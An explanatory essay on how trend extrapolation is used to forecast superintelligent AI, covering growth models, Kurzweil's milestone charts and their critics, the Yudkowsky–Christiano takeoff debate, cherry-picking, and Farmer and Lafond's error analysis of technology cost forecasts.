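# Extrapolating technological trends to superintelligent machines, and where it is reliable

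## What trend extrapolation is, and what an argument for superintelligence asks of it

Trend extrapolation means projecting a measured quantity beyond the data by assuming that its past pattern of change will continue. Demographers project populations this way, and chip manufacturers have long used it to plan new products. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it more boldly, arguing from records of computing speed, spending, test results or factory output that people will build machines far more capable than themselves, often by a stated year.

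### Patterns of growth

A forecaster has to say which pattern is supposed to continue, because "growing fast" covers several.

Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by a constant percentage in each period: x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. Its doubling time, ln 2 / g, is constant, and its graph on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. Exponential growth can be slow if the rate is low. A blogger at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make anyone rich quickly. The account takes about 70 years to double, while computing power, which the same blogger said was growing at 60% a year, takes about a year and a half.

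Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the quantity, which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at time T, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve, x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, x₀ is the value at t = 0, and r is the growth rate when x is far below K.

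In this table, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year. The hyperbolic one has T = 10 years, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 5 and r = 0.125.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 7.39 | no value | 3.76 |
| 40 | 54.60 | no value | 4.87 |

After two years, the values on the three curves are within 3% of one another. A forecaster whose measurements have an error of that size could fit all three curves to the data, and so could not choose between 2 and 10 as the forecast for year nine.

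*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats hyperbolic growth as a possible result of AI systems speeding up AI research. It adds that in finite systems, friction typically slows growth long before the date when the curve would reach infinity, so the whole course is S-shaped.

### The quantities and the targets

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations available for or used in training and running AI systems. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers can plot compute, effective compute, benchmark scores and time horizons over time.

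What is being forecast is harder to define. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that the research organisation RAND published in April, refers instead to most economically valuable work. The wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 poll of AI researchers cited in the RAND survey, the median estimate for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2116 for the full automation of labour.

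In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and one cannot hold a conversation with "the scientific community". Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind instead compare superintelligence with a collective. It must reliably outperform, on virtually any task, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine much smarter than any living physicist or diplomat would meet Bostrom's definition but could fall well short of theirs, so a forecast of "superintelligence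 by 2035" can be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

### Where the argument came from

In an early argument that machines would overtake people, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) reasoned from a definition rather than a trend. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but his reasoning about the explosion gives no basis for that date.

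In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He estimated the processing power and memory needed to match the brain, and extrapolated past hardware trends to predict cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. His explanation for AI's long stagnation, which Bostrom quotes, was that computers had become cheaper but budgets had shrunk just as fast. Laboratories that had used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s were working on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, and their programs had run at about a million instructions per second for decades. When the available machines finally sped up in the 1990s, programs began to read text and recognise speech.

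Bostrom made Moravec's estimate part of a longer argument, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used charts of accelerating progress to project a "Singularity" in the middle of this century.

### The four steps

Bostrom's paper is a useful specimen because he kept its parts separate. Arguments of this type have four:

1. A quantity has grown regularly.
2. It will go on growing in the same way until some future date.
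3. At some level it yields a named ability, such as human-level AI.
4. That ability leads to superintelligence by a certain date.

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, and processor speed was doubling every 12 to 18 months. Bostrom expected this trend to last another ten or fifteen years. He estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. At that rate of doubling, supercomputers would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high figure between 2015 and 2024. He thought researchers would also have to learn enough about the brain's architecture and learning rules to imitate them, and his "wild guess" was that this would take fifteen years. In the later essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* he conceded that the software problem was harder to analyse rigorously. He expected that once human-level AI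 existed, AIs would help to build better AIs, and that even without new software each doubling of processor speed would let them think twice as fast.

Bostrom's hardware forecast held up. In a postscript of October 2005, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing the lower estimate for the brain early in his forecast window. He also noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This does not refute him, because he had allowed up to a decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and the true requirement might be closer to 10^17 operations per second.

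A record of growth is little evidence that the growth will bring the ability expected from it. One forecaster could be convinced that human-level AI needs 10^14 operations per second, and another that no amount of computing power will be enough without a new idea, while both expect the same supercomputer in 2005. When it arrives on time, neither has any reason to move towards the other's view, and more data on hardware growth wouldn't give them one.

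A record in which the quantity and the ability vary together could move them. Moravec's account of the stagnation was a loose attempt at one. Scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's error rate and the compute and data used to train it, are a much tighter one, and they have held over several orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues accept them as highly predictive over a limited range, and cite cases in which the simple forms break down. But error rate is not a close measure of general intelligence, and these records cover only existing machines, so nobody has a data point for superintelligence at any level of compute.

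The step from human-level AI to superintelligence then needs separate evidence. One position that Sarma and colleagues describe is that AI systems that automate AI research would compress years of progress into months or weeks. Another is that superintelligence would come a decade or more after that research is fully automated, because hardware, data or missing theoretical insights would slow progress.

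### What can support a step

People defend these steps with quite different kinds of reasons, and Moore's law illustrates them all. The name originally referred to the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, but many writers now use it for exponential improvement in the cost or performance of any technology.

Taken as an observed regularity, Moore's law is just the pattern in the data. It had held through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, which Bostrom took as some inductive reason to trust it for another ten or fifteen years. He wrote that computer speed might well keep doubling after 2012, but that nobody could use Moore's law to argue that it would.

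A causal model specifies what drives the pattern and therefore what would break it. One driver of Moore's law was money. In the late 1990s a new chip took about 400 engineers and a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, so Bostrom thought progress could slow once funding levelled off. Another driver was expectation. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues), because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve.

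Genewein and colleagues take a step towards such a model by breaking the growth of effective compute into three factors: hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Together these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to tenfold, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. A reader who doubts that investment can keep growing can remove that factor. On their figures, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall by at least a factor of four a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. However, every part of such a model needs an estimate. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes to one uncertain parameter can shift the answer by decades in models that derive the date of AGI from brain-based thresholds.

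Engineering reasoning works out what physical law permits. A given volume of matter can store and process only a limited amount of information, and a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time. Bostrom concluded from these limits that exponential growth in computing must end some day. Genewein and colleagues use a mathematical ceiling, an ideal agent called AIXI, which achieves the best possible average score over all computable tasks and which no computer can run exactly. Any real superintelligence lies somewhere below that ceiling. Arguments like these can establish that a thing is possible or impossible, but not when it will happen. As Bostrom put it, a feasibility study shows at best "what will happen given that people want it to happen".

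### Surveys, markets and scenarios

Extrapolation has competitors, and Sarma and colleagues compare them. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the human authors directed and checked, and they do not present it as a systematic review.)

In expert surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later, though an older and rather small set of predictions suggests that experts tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for a less demanding target fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe a single course of events in detail. Their defenders say that this forces critics to name the step they reject, while sceptics answer that a series of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole.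 Extrapolation has the advantage over these methods of starting from data that others can check, but it assumes continuity and so cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau.

Sarma and colleagues also rate the robustness of the usual signals. They rate trends in compute and capital investment high, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and specific dates for AGI low, so their confidence falls as the claims move from recorded growth to dated forecasts. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates high, arguing that independent methods agree on it. That rating seems generous, because survey respondents, bettors and modellers have all been looking at much the same curves, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared networks and incentives can produce correlated errors.

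### Is the world trending toward it at all?

Holden Karnofsky raised a more basic difficulty in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021). By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular by automating the work that advances science and technology. Forecasters can extend the population curve to estimate when world population will reach ten billion, but they have no comparable curve for the "transformativeness of AI".

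He also did not expect AI to gain abilities in a convenient order, passing fourth-grade science exams one year, fifth-grade exams the next, and so on up to Nobel-worthy research. Computers beat the best humans at chess long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. If AI instead matched the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might show few signs of scientific ability until very near the end.

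Karnofsky's remedy was to project an underlying quantity. Water at 150°F shows no bubbles, but someone who has watched its temperature rise from 70° can predict that it will boil at 212°. Early in 2020, there were few COVID-19 cases and hospitals were quiet, but the growth rate pointed to an emergency. Karnofsky hoped to use the size and cost of AI models in the same way, and he estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

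The analogies support extending a curve better than they support claims about what comes after. People know that water boils at 212° because they have boiled it before, and doctors in 2020 knew roughly what a severe respiratory infection does to a hospital. For AI, the equivalent of the boiling point is itself disputed. Karnofsky's general reason for expecting one is that brains are numerous and need no rare materials, which is an engineering argument that gives no date.

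Karnofsky considered plotting capability directly, but gave up because experts would fiercely dispute every vertical axis he could think of. One researcher friend would call a new result huge and another would call the same result minor. He mentioned a hypothetical sequence in which AI first does whatever a human can do in one second, and then whatever a human can do in ten. This closely resembles the time horizon that researchers began to measure in 2025. The time horizon gives the axis a unit, but it doesn't determine where to draw the horizontal line on Karnofsky's imaginary chart that marks the level at which AI becomes transformative.

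## Choosing the data without cherry-picking

Before fitting a line, a forecaster has to decide what to measure, what period to cover, which cases to include and how to scale the axes. Any of these decisions can produce or hide a trend. Cherry-picking means making them to get the trend one wants, and leaving out the data that don't show it. Even an honest forecaster can cherry-pick. Someone who tries six measures and publishes only the one that gives a clean line has done so, even if every number on the chart is correct.

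### How a choice makes a trend

Solar power shows how much a forecast can depend on which quantity is extrapolated. In 2011 Ray Kurzweil pointed out that the world's total solar output had been doubling every two years, and argued that eight more doublings would make it match the world's energy use. But the amount of solar power a dollar could buy was doubling only about once a decade. Both are reasonable measures of progress in solar energy, but eight doublings take 16 years at the first rate and 80 at the second.

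The start date can matter as much. The Dow Jones index of American shares stood at about 1,000 in early 1966, a little under 800 in August 1982 and about 11,500 at the end of 1999. A trend line from 1966 to 1999 gives growth of 7.5% a year and puts the index at 36,000 in about 2015. Starting at the 1982 low gives almost 17% a year and puts it there in 2007. The index reached 36,000 in November 2021. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on failed forecasts, cites the 1999 book *Dow 36,000*, whose authors treated a run of recent gains as normal. One reader of the essay defended extrapolation, pointing to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasting, in which simple trend projection did better than the pundits.

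Stopping the record early can hide a slowdown. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the total oil the United States had produced since 1859. The two curves fitted about equally well with data up to 1951, but the exponential fitted worse and worse as he added later years.

The choice of axes also affects where an exponential trend seems to take off. As Modis points out, an exponential has no "knee", Kurzweil's frequent term for the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that technology was just reaching this stage. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, then on a chart whose vertical axis stops at 1,000 it seems to lie flat for several years and shoot up just before year ten. On a chart whose axis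 stops at a million, the same curve seems to lie flat well past year ten and shoot up just before year twenty, and on a logarithmic axis it is a straight line.

### The "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. His law holds that evolution inherently speeds up, and that technology continues the biological process. In *The Six Epochs* he wrote that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in fundamental technical approach, doubles every decade. If each decade brings twice as much progress as the one before, the twentieth century adds up to about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first to about 20,000. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on a measured rate of paradigm shifts, and Kurzweil needed a list of them to measure that rate.

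His chart *Countdown to Singularity* uses such a list, running from the first life on Earth to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present.

Almost any list of remembered milestones will form a roughly straight line when the gap after each event is plotted against the event's age on logarithmic axes. For example, made-up events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago have gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years between them. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the event before it, so the three points lie exactly on a line with a slope of one.

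The spacing doesn't have to be so neat. If one event is a years old and the next is b years old, the gap is a − b, and

log(gap) = log a + log(1 − b/a).

As long as each event is no more than half as old as the one before, the gap between them is between half and all of the earlier event's age. Kurzweil's chart covers about eight powers of ten, and a factor of two is hard to see on that scale.

The date of the chart makes no difference either. Here are two chroniclers who lived 500 years apart and remembered events of the same ages:

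| Year of writing | Remembered milestones | Ages in years | Years to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 500, 1400, 1490, 1499 | 1,000, 100, 10, 1 | 900, 90, 9 |
| 2000 | 1000, 1900, 1990, 1999 | 1,000, 100, 10, 1 | 900, 90, 9 |

Their charts are identical. If the gaps between events are proportional to the events' age, the rate of events is proportional to 1/age, which becomes infinite at age zero. This is hyperbolic growth, and *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis* credits Kurzweil as one of the first to arrange history along such a curve. Because age is counted back from the chronicler's own time, the chronicler of 1500 would place the singularity in 1500.

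Forgetting alone is enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that one equally important event had happened every year for the past thousand years. About 900 of these events would be between 100 and 1,000 years old, 90 would be between 10 and 100, and nine would be between 1 and 10. A chronicler who remembers one event from each group will have a list much like the invented one, and a chart of it will show accelerating change even though nothing accelerated. Technological change has probably sped up since the Stone Age, but the line would look straight whether or not it had.

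In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, Kevin Drum accepted Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines but complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. That meant the singularity should have been imminent, he wrote, though Kurzweil had put it 40 years away.

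Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is invalid because its time axis cannot reach into the future. He had meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. For a projection, he would use a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, as he had when plotting how long inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use. He added that neither exponential growth nor even "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, ever reaches a mathematical singularity.

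He is right about the time axis, but Drum had extended the line only through the recent past, where the axis works. The decades missing from Kurzweil's chart were also the ones that mattered. If change had been accelerating hyperbolically towards 2045, gaps would shrink in proportion to the time remaining until then. On a chart made in 2000, the milestone of the year 1000 would have a gap of 0.9 × 1,045, or about 940 years, too close to the invented list's 900 to tell apart on the chart. The milestone of 1990 would have a gap of about 50 years, where the invented list has 9. Only the newest points could distinguish a singularity in 2045 from one at the time the chart was drawn, and Kurzweil's chart stopped before most of them.

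### Fifteen lists that agree

Some critics suspected that Kurzweil had charted only the events that fell on the line. He answered with a second chart built from fifteen lists that Modis had gathered for his own work, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points from all fifteen lists scatter around a similar line.

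Using lists from different compilers is a good answer to the charge that one man chose convenient events. But all the compilers lived at about the same time and knew more about recent events, so combining their lists doesn't remove that bias. Several also set out to record the steps that led to humans, such as the first orangutan in one list, so their entries cluster towards the present by design.

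Kurzweil's published figures for the lists contain two further oddities. The *Britannica* list ends with the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago, followed by an "event" called "Present", which gives a gap of 99,999 years. The time from any event to the present is its age, so a point made this way must fall on the line. Sagan's list has ten entries between 4,800 and 500 years ago, from the first Egyptian dynasties to the Renaissance, and they arrive at a steady pace, 400 or 500 years apart. That flat stretch would be hard to see on a log-log chart with fourteen other lists.

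### Modis's objections and Kurzweil's defence

Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, rejects the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from these lists. He calculates that if milestones had kept multiplying exponentially, 2025 alone would have brought more of them than the whole twentieth century. Whether 2025 did so depends on what counts as one milestone. Modis merged the lists into a "canonical" set with three entries for the twentieth century, one of which combines DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the cold war and Sputnik. By that standard, a year could hardly contain more than one milestone, though someone who counted every notable result in biology or computing separately could find dozens in 2025.

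Modis also criticises how Kurzweil judged his fits. Kurzweil relied on r², a measure of correlation, which was close to 1 for an exponential fitted to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Modis objects that two straight lines, one nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal, correlate perfectly although neither describes the other well. He prefers chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between curve and data after scaling them by the expected error, so a lower score is better. The exponential scored 3,250 and a logistic curve 1,112. Modis is right about r², but the difference in scores is weaker evidence for the logistic curve than it looks. A logistic curve can closely approximate an exponential and has one more adjustable parameter, so it could hardly have scored worse.

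In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said he had never proposed the law that Modis attacked. His law of accelerating returns concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, which do not include GDP, population, car accidents or AIDS cases. He said that even the number of transistors on a chip applies to only one passing method of computing, and that the proper measure, calculations per second per constant dollar, had risen for over a century without slowing down.

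Kurzweil is plainly right to exclude car accidents from his law. GDP is harder to exclude, because *The Six Epochs* lists "the size of the economy" among the things to which acceleration applies. If the law covers the economy only when its curve looks exponential, no economic data can count against the law. The narrower law about calculations per dollar may be true, and it is much easier to test if its scope stays as Kurzweil defined it in 2012.

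### Technologies that left their trend

In 1936 the DC-3 airliner cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and in 1976 Concorde entered service at about 1,340. Extrapolating exponential growth from those two aircraft gives a speed of over 14,000 miles an hour for airliners in 2026. Concorde retired in 2003, and airliners now fly at less than half its speed.

Processor clock rates, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose from 5 megahertz in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in its Pentium 4 of 2004. Twenty more years at that pace would have brought them to over 600 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop chips of 2024 reached about 6. The cost of building an American nuclear reactor, per unit of capacity, fell until the late 1960s and then rose severalfold after adjusting for inflation.

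Books about accelerating progress usually leave out the trends that stalled, which distorts the odds that a trend will continue. Suppose that 100 technologies begin to improve exponentially and that half of those still improving stop each decade. After 40 years, about six are left. A writer who collects only those six sees that each kept its pace for 40 years and concludes that exponential trends are very durable. Yet each of the six still has only a one in two chance of lasting another decade.

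A fair sample therefore requires choosing technologies by a rule that ignores how they turned out. One such rule would be to include every technology that had improved exponentially for ten years by 1960, and follow them all to the present. That sample would include supersonic airliners and the reactors that cost too much to finish. Researchers have tested forecasting methods on a set of 53 technologies that partly meets this standard, but it probably includes too few early failures, because people seldom keep long records of them.

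Clock rates also show why one trend can end while related trends continue. Chips kept doing more calculations per second after their clocks stopped speeding up, because engineers got more work out of each cycle and put several processors on a chip. In 2005, someone forecasting the speed of calculations that must be done one after another had more reason to worry than someone forecasting calculations per dollar.

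### Yudkowsky and Christiano on finding a line afterwards

In 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether trend lines can be trusted at all when people can choose them after the fact. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy gradually, by the standards of such forecasts. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expects a far more abrupt change, with little sign of it in economic statistics beforehand.

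Christiano's case rests partly on the history of technology, where a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes before the one that matters. Yudkowsky replied that someone can always find the precursors in hindsight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said it added few new ideas to earlier AI but broke the trend in playing strength. A forecast made beforehand supports him. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that Go programs were gaining about one dan, or grade, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee two years later. In a further published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and asked him whether he would expect a graph of chess programs to show one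 when they adopted neural networks.

Language models were a cleaner example in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reproduces a chart on which OpenAI's GPT models mostly continue an older trend in perplexity. Yudkowsky called this sort of argument a "shell game", in which the abilities people care about appear in jumps, but someone points to a smooth underlying trend and tells everyone to expect smooth progress in the abilities.

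Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was happy to predict gradual change in the jobs AI does, in how much people pay for it and in any benchmark then in use. If Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose another, and if he couldn't, Christiano would remain sceptical.

Christiano's offer is the right way to fix the fault that Yudkowsky found, because nobody can choose a measure for how well it fits data that don't exist yet. But it works only if the two sides predict different data, and here they mostly predicted the same data, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until a sudden catastrophe.

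Christiano and Yudkowsky did eventually find a forecast on which they differed. Christiano gave an AI system an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, after first saying 4%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability, it at least doubles the odds in his favour, which is useful evidence but far from enough to settle how AI will develop. Christiano had also warned that the record of theorem-proving programs was too short to project that far ahead, so the result is weak evidence about trends with a longer history.

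Yudkowsky and Christiano could also cherry-pick their historical cases. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano cited chess programs, ships, computers and world output. Each picked examples he found instructive, and neither had a rule that required him to include the other's.

Yudkowsky's side has since put the point more mildly. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, accepts that a trend that has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. The remaining objection is that a measure of AI that follows a straight line is easy to find, but it is much harder to know what a given value of that measure means.

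### Tests for a reader

A reader who meets a striking trend can put six questions to it, most of which need no statistics.

1. **Did somebody fix the measure in advance?** A dated publication is enough. Gordon Moore chose the number of components on a chip in 1965, before nearly all of the record that made his law famous. Compilers choose historical milestones after the fact.

2. **Are the failures included?** Ask how a case got onto the chart. If the rule was "technologies that changed the world", the chart cannot tell anyone how often a promising technology does so.

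3. **Does the slope survive another start date?** Refit the line without the first quarter of the data, then without the last. Moore began with a doubling every year and by 1975 had moved to every two years. Over two decades, the first rate multiplies a quantity by about a million and the second by about a thousand. The measured doubling time of AI time horizons also changes with the start date.

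4. **Do rival measures agree?** When they don't, as with solar output and solar power per dollar, the forecast should use the one closer to the outcome in question, and the forecaster should publish the other beside it.

5. **Is there a known cause?** Clock rates rose because smaller transistors could switch faster without making a chip much hotter. By about 2005 that had stopped being true. An engineer who knew the cause could watch the heat and see the end coming, while someone with only the curve had to wait for it to bend.

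6. **What would count against it?** Modis made a claim that could fail. He wrote in 2012 that the number of transistors in a microprocessor would grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. The newest Intel chip on his chart had about 3 billion. In 2021 Apple began selling one with 57 billion.

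## Fitting a trend and stating its error

In constant dollars, the price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, and from 1980 onwards it fell by about 10% a year. It is easy to extend that trend to 2030 but harder to estimate how likely the actual price is to be at least double the projected one, and a forecast without that estimate is hard to act on.

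Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts against cost records for 53 technologies. They forecast later costs using only the data available at some earlier date, then compared the forecasts with what had happened. This out-of-sample test checks a trend against data that played no part in fitting it. It is much stricter than measuring how well a line fits its own data, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any past data.

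### A random walk with drift

The general form of Moore's law is p_t = p₀·e^(μt), where p_t is the cost of one unit in year t and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The logarithm of the cost follows a straight line with slope μ. Forecasters usually draw the best-fitting line through all the points and treat the scatter around it as noise. They assume that an unusually high cost in one year doesn't affect later costs, so they expect the next year's cost to be back near the line.

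Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that each year starts from where the last one ended:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, and n_t is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's yearly volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. If a shortage pushes the cost 20% above its trend, the best forecast is that the cost will fall from the new level at the old rate.

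The two assumptions can give quite different forecasts. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a line to the cost of solar electricity from 1977 to 2009. The cost had risen in the last few years, partly because materials had become more expensive, so the line ended well below the latest figure and the forecast for the next year was a sharp drop. A random-walk forecast would have started from the latest figure. Farmer and Lafond report that random-walk forecasts are more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

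To estimate the drift, they averaged the m most recent yearly changes in y. Everything between the first and last points cancels, which leaves

μ̂ = (y_t − y_(t−m)) / m,

where the hat marks an estimate. An unusual starting year can therefore distort the whole forecast. Because m counts changes, m = 6 requires seven annual figures. The forecast for τ years ahead is y_t + μ̂τ.

### Two sources of error

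Even if the random walk describes a technology correctly and the yearly shocks are independent, the forecast can go wrong in two ways.

1. New shocks arrive after the forecast. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute τK².
2. The forecaster has the wrong slope. The estimate μ̂ is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The forecaster repeats the mistake in every future year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². This contributes τ²K²/m.

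Past shocks cause the error in the slope and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The standard error is the square root of this. With m = 6, it is K√(3 + 9/6) ≈ 2.1K at three years and K√(10 + 100/6) ≈ 5.2K at ten.

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | 3 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
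|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.1K | 5.2K | 9.3K |
| 16 | 1.9K | 4.0K | 6.7K |
| 33 | 1.8K | 3.6K | 5.7K |

The two parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the slope is the larger part. A longer record reduces only that part, so even a forecaster who knew the slope exactly would have a standard error of 3.2K at ten years.

Because y is a logarithm, these errors multiply or divide the cost. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, so a trend fitted to six yearly changes has a standard error of about 0.77 at ten years. One standard error therefore corresponds to multiplying or dividing the projected price by about 2.2.

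In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K, and six changes give only a rough estimate. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but makes large errors more likely. With m = 6, a 95% range extends 2.6 standard errors on each side instead of 2.0. In the solar example, that range runs from a seventh of the projected price to seven times it.

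### The test on 53 technologies

Most of the cost records came from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, whose compilers had included whatever data they could find. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, milk, wind turbines and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity.

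They applied this filter to each complete record, which nobody making a forecast at the time could have seen. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back could fail the filter, and its bad forecasts would drop out of the test. This comes on top of the shortage of early failures in such collections. The results are therefore most reliable for technologies already known to improve over the long run, and nuclear power in the 1960s would have looked like one of those. (Expert opinion was no safer there. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.)

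For each technology and each possible starting year, they fitted the drift and volatility to the latest five changes and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. They used such short records to get many forecasts to test. When they lengthened the record to 16 changes, errors shrank about as much as the formula implies, which suggests that the trends were reasonably stable.

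A 10% forecast error is large for milk, which has a yearly volatility of 0.02, but trivial for DNA sequencing, which has one of 0.83. To compare errors across technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by that technology's estimated volatility, K, and by √(τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, the scaled errors for milk two years ahead and for transistors 15 years ahead should follow the same Student distribution.

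The errors grew with time roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for autocorrelation, the rescaled errors of all the technologies fell close to a single Student distribution. Because many of the forecasts overlapped, Farmer and Lafond checked the fit by simulating 10,000 data sets with the same structure and testing each in the same way. Depending on the measure, 16% to 21% of the simulated sets departed further from the Student distribution than the real data did, so chance could easily explain the remaining misfit.

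### Runs of good and bad years

Autocorrelation means that a year's change is related to the changes before it. Farmer and Lafond's extended model is

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1),

where v_t is this year's new shock and a fraction θ of last year's shock arrives again. When θ is positive, good and bad years come in runs and cancel less over time, so a technology with the same yearly volatility strays further from its trend. Annual data can produce some of this by themselves. If a cost moves at random from month to month, its yearly averages will show correlated changes.

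For long records and distant forecasts, autocorrelation multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With Farmer and Lafond's best value, θ = 0.63, this factor is 1.9, which raises the standard error by nearly 40%. For m = 6, their full formula gives a standard error of 2.6K at three years and 6.8K at ten, compared with 2.1K and 5.2K without autocorrelation.

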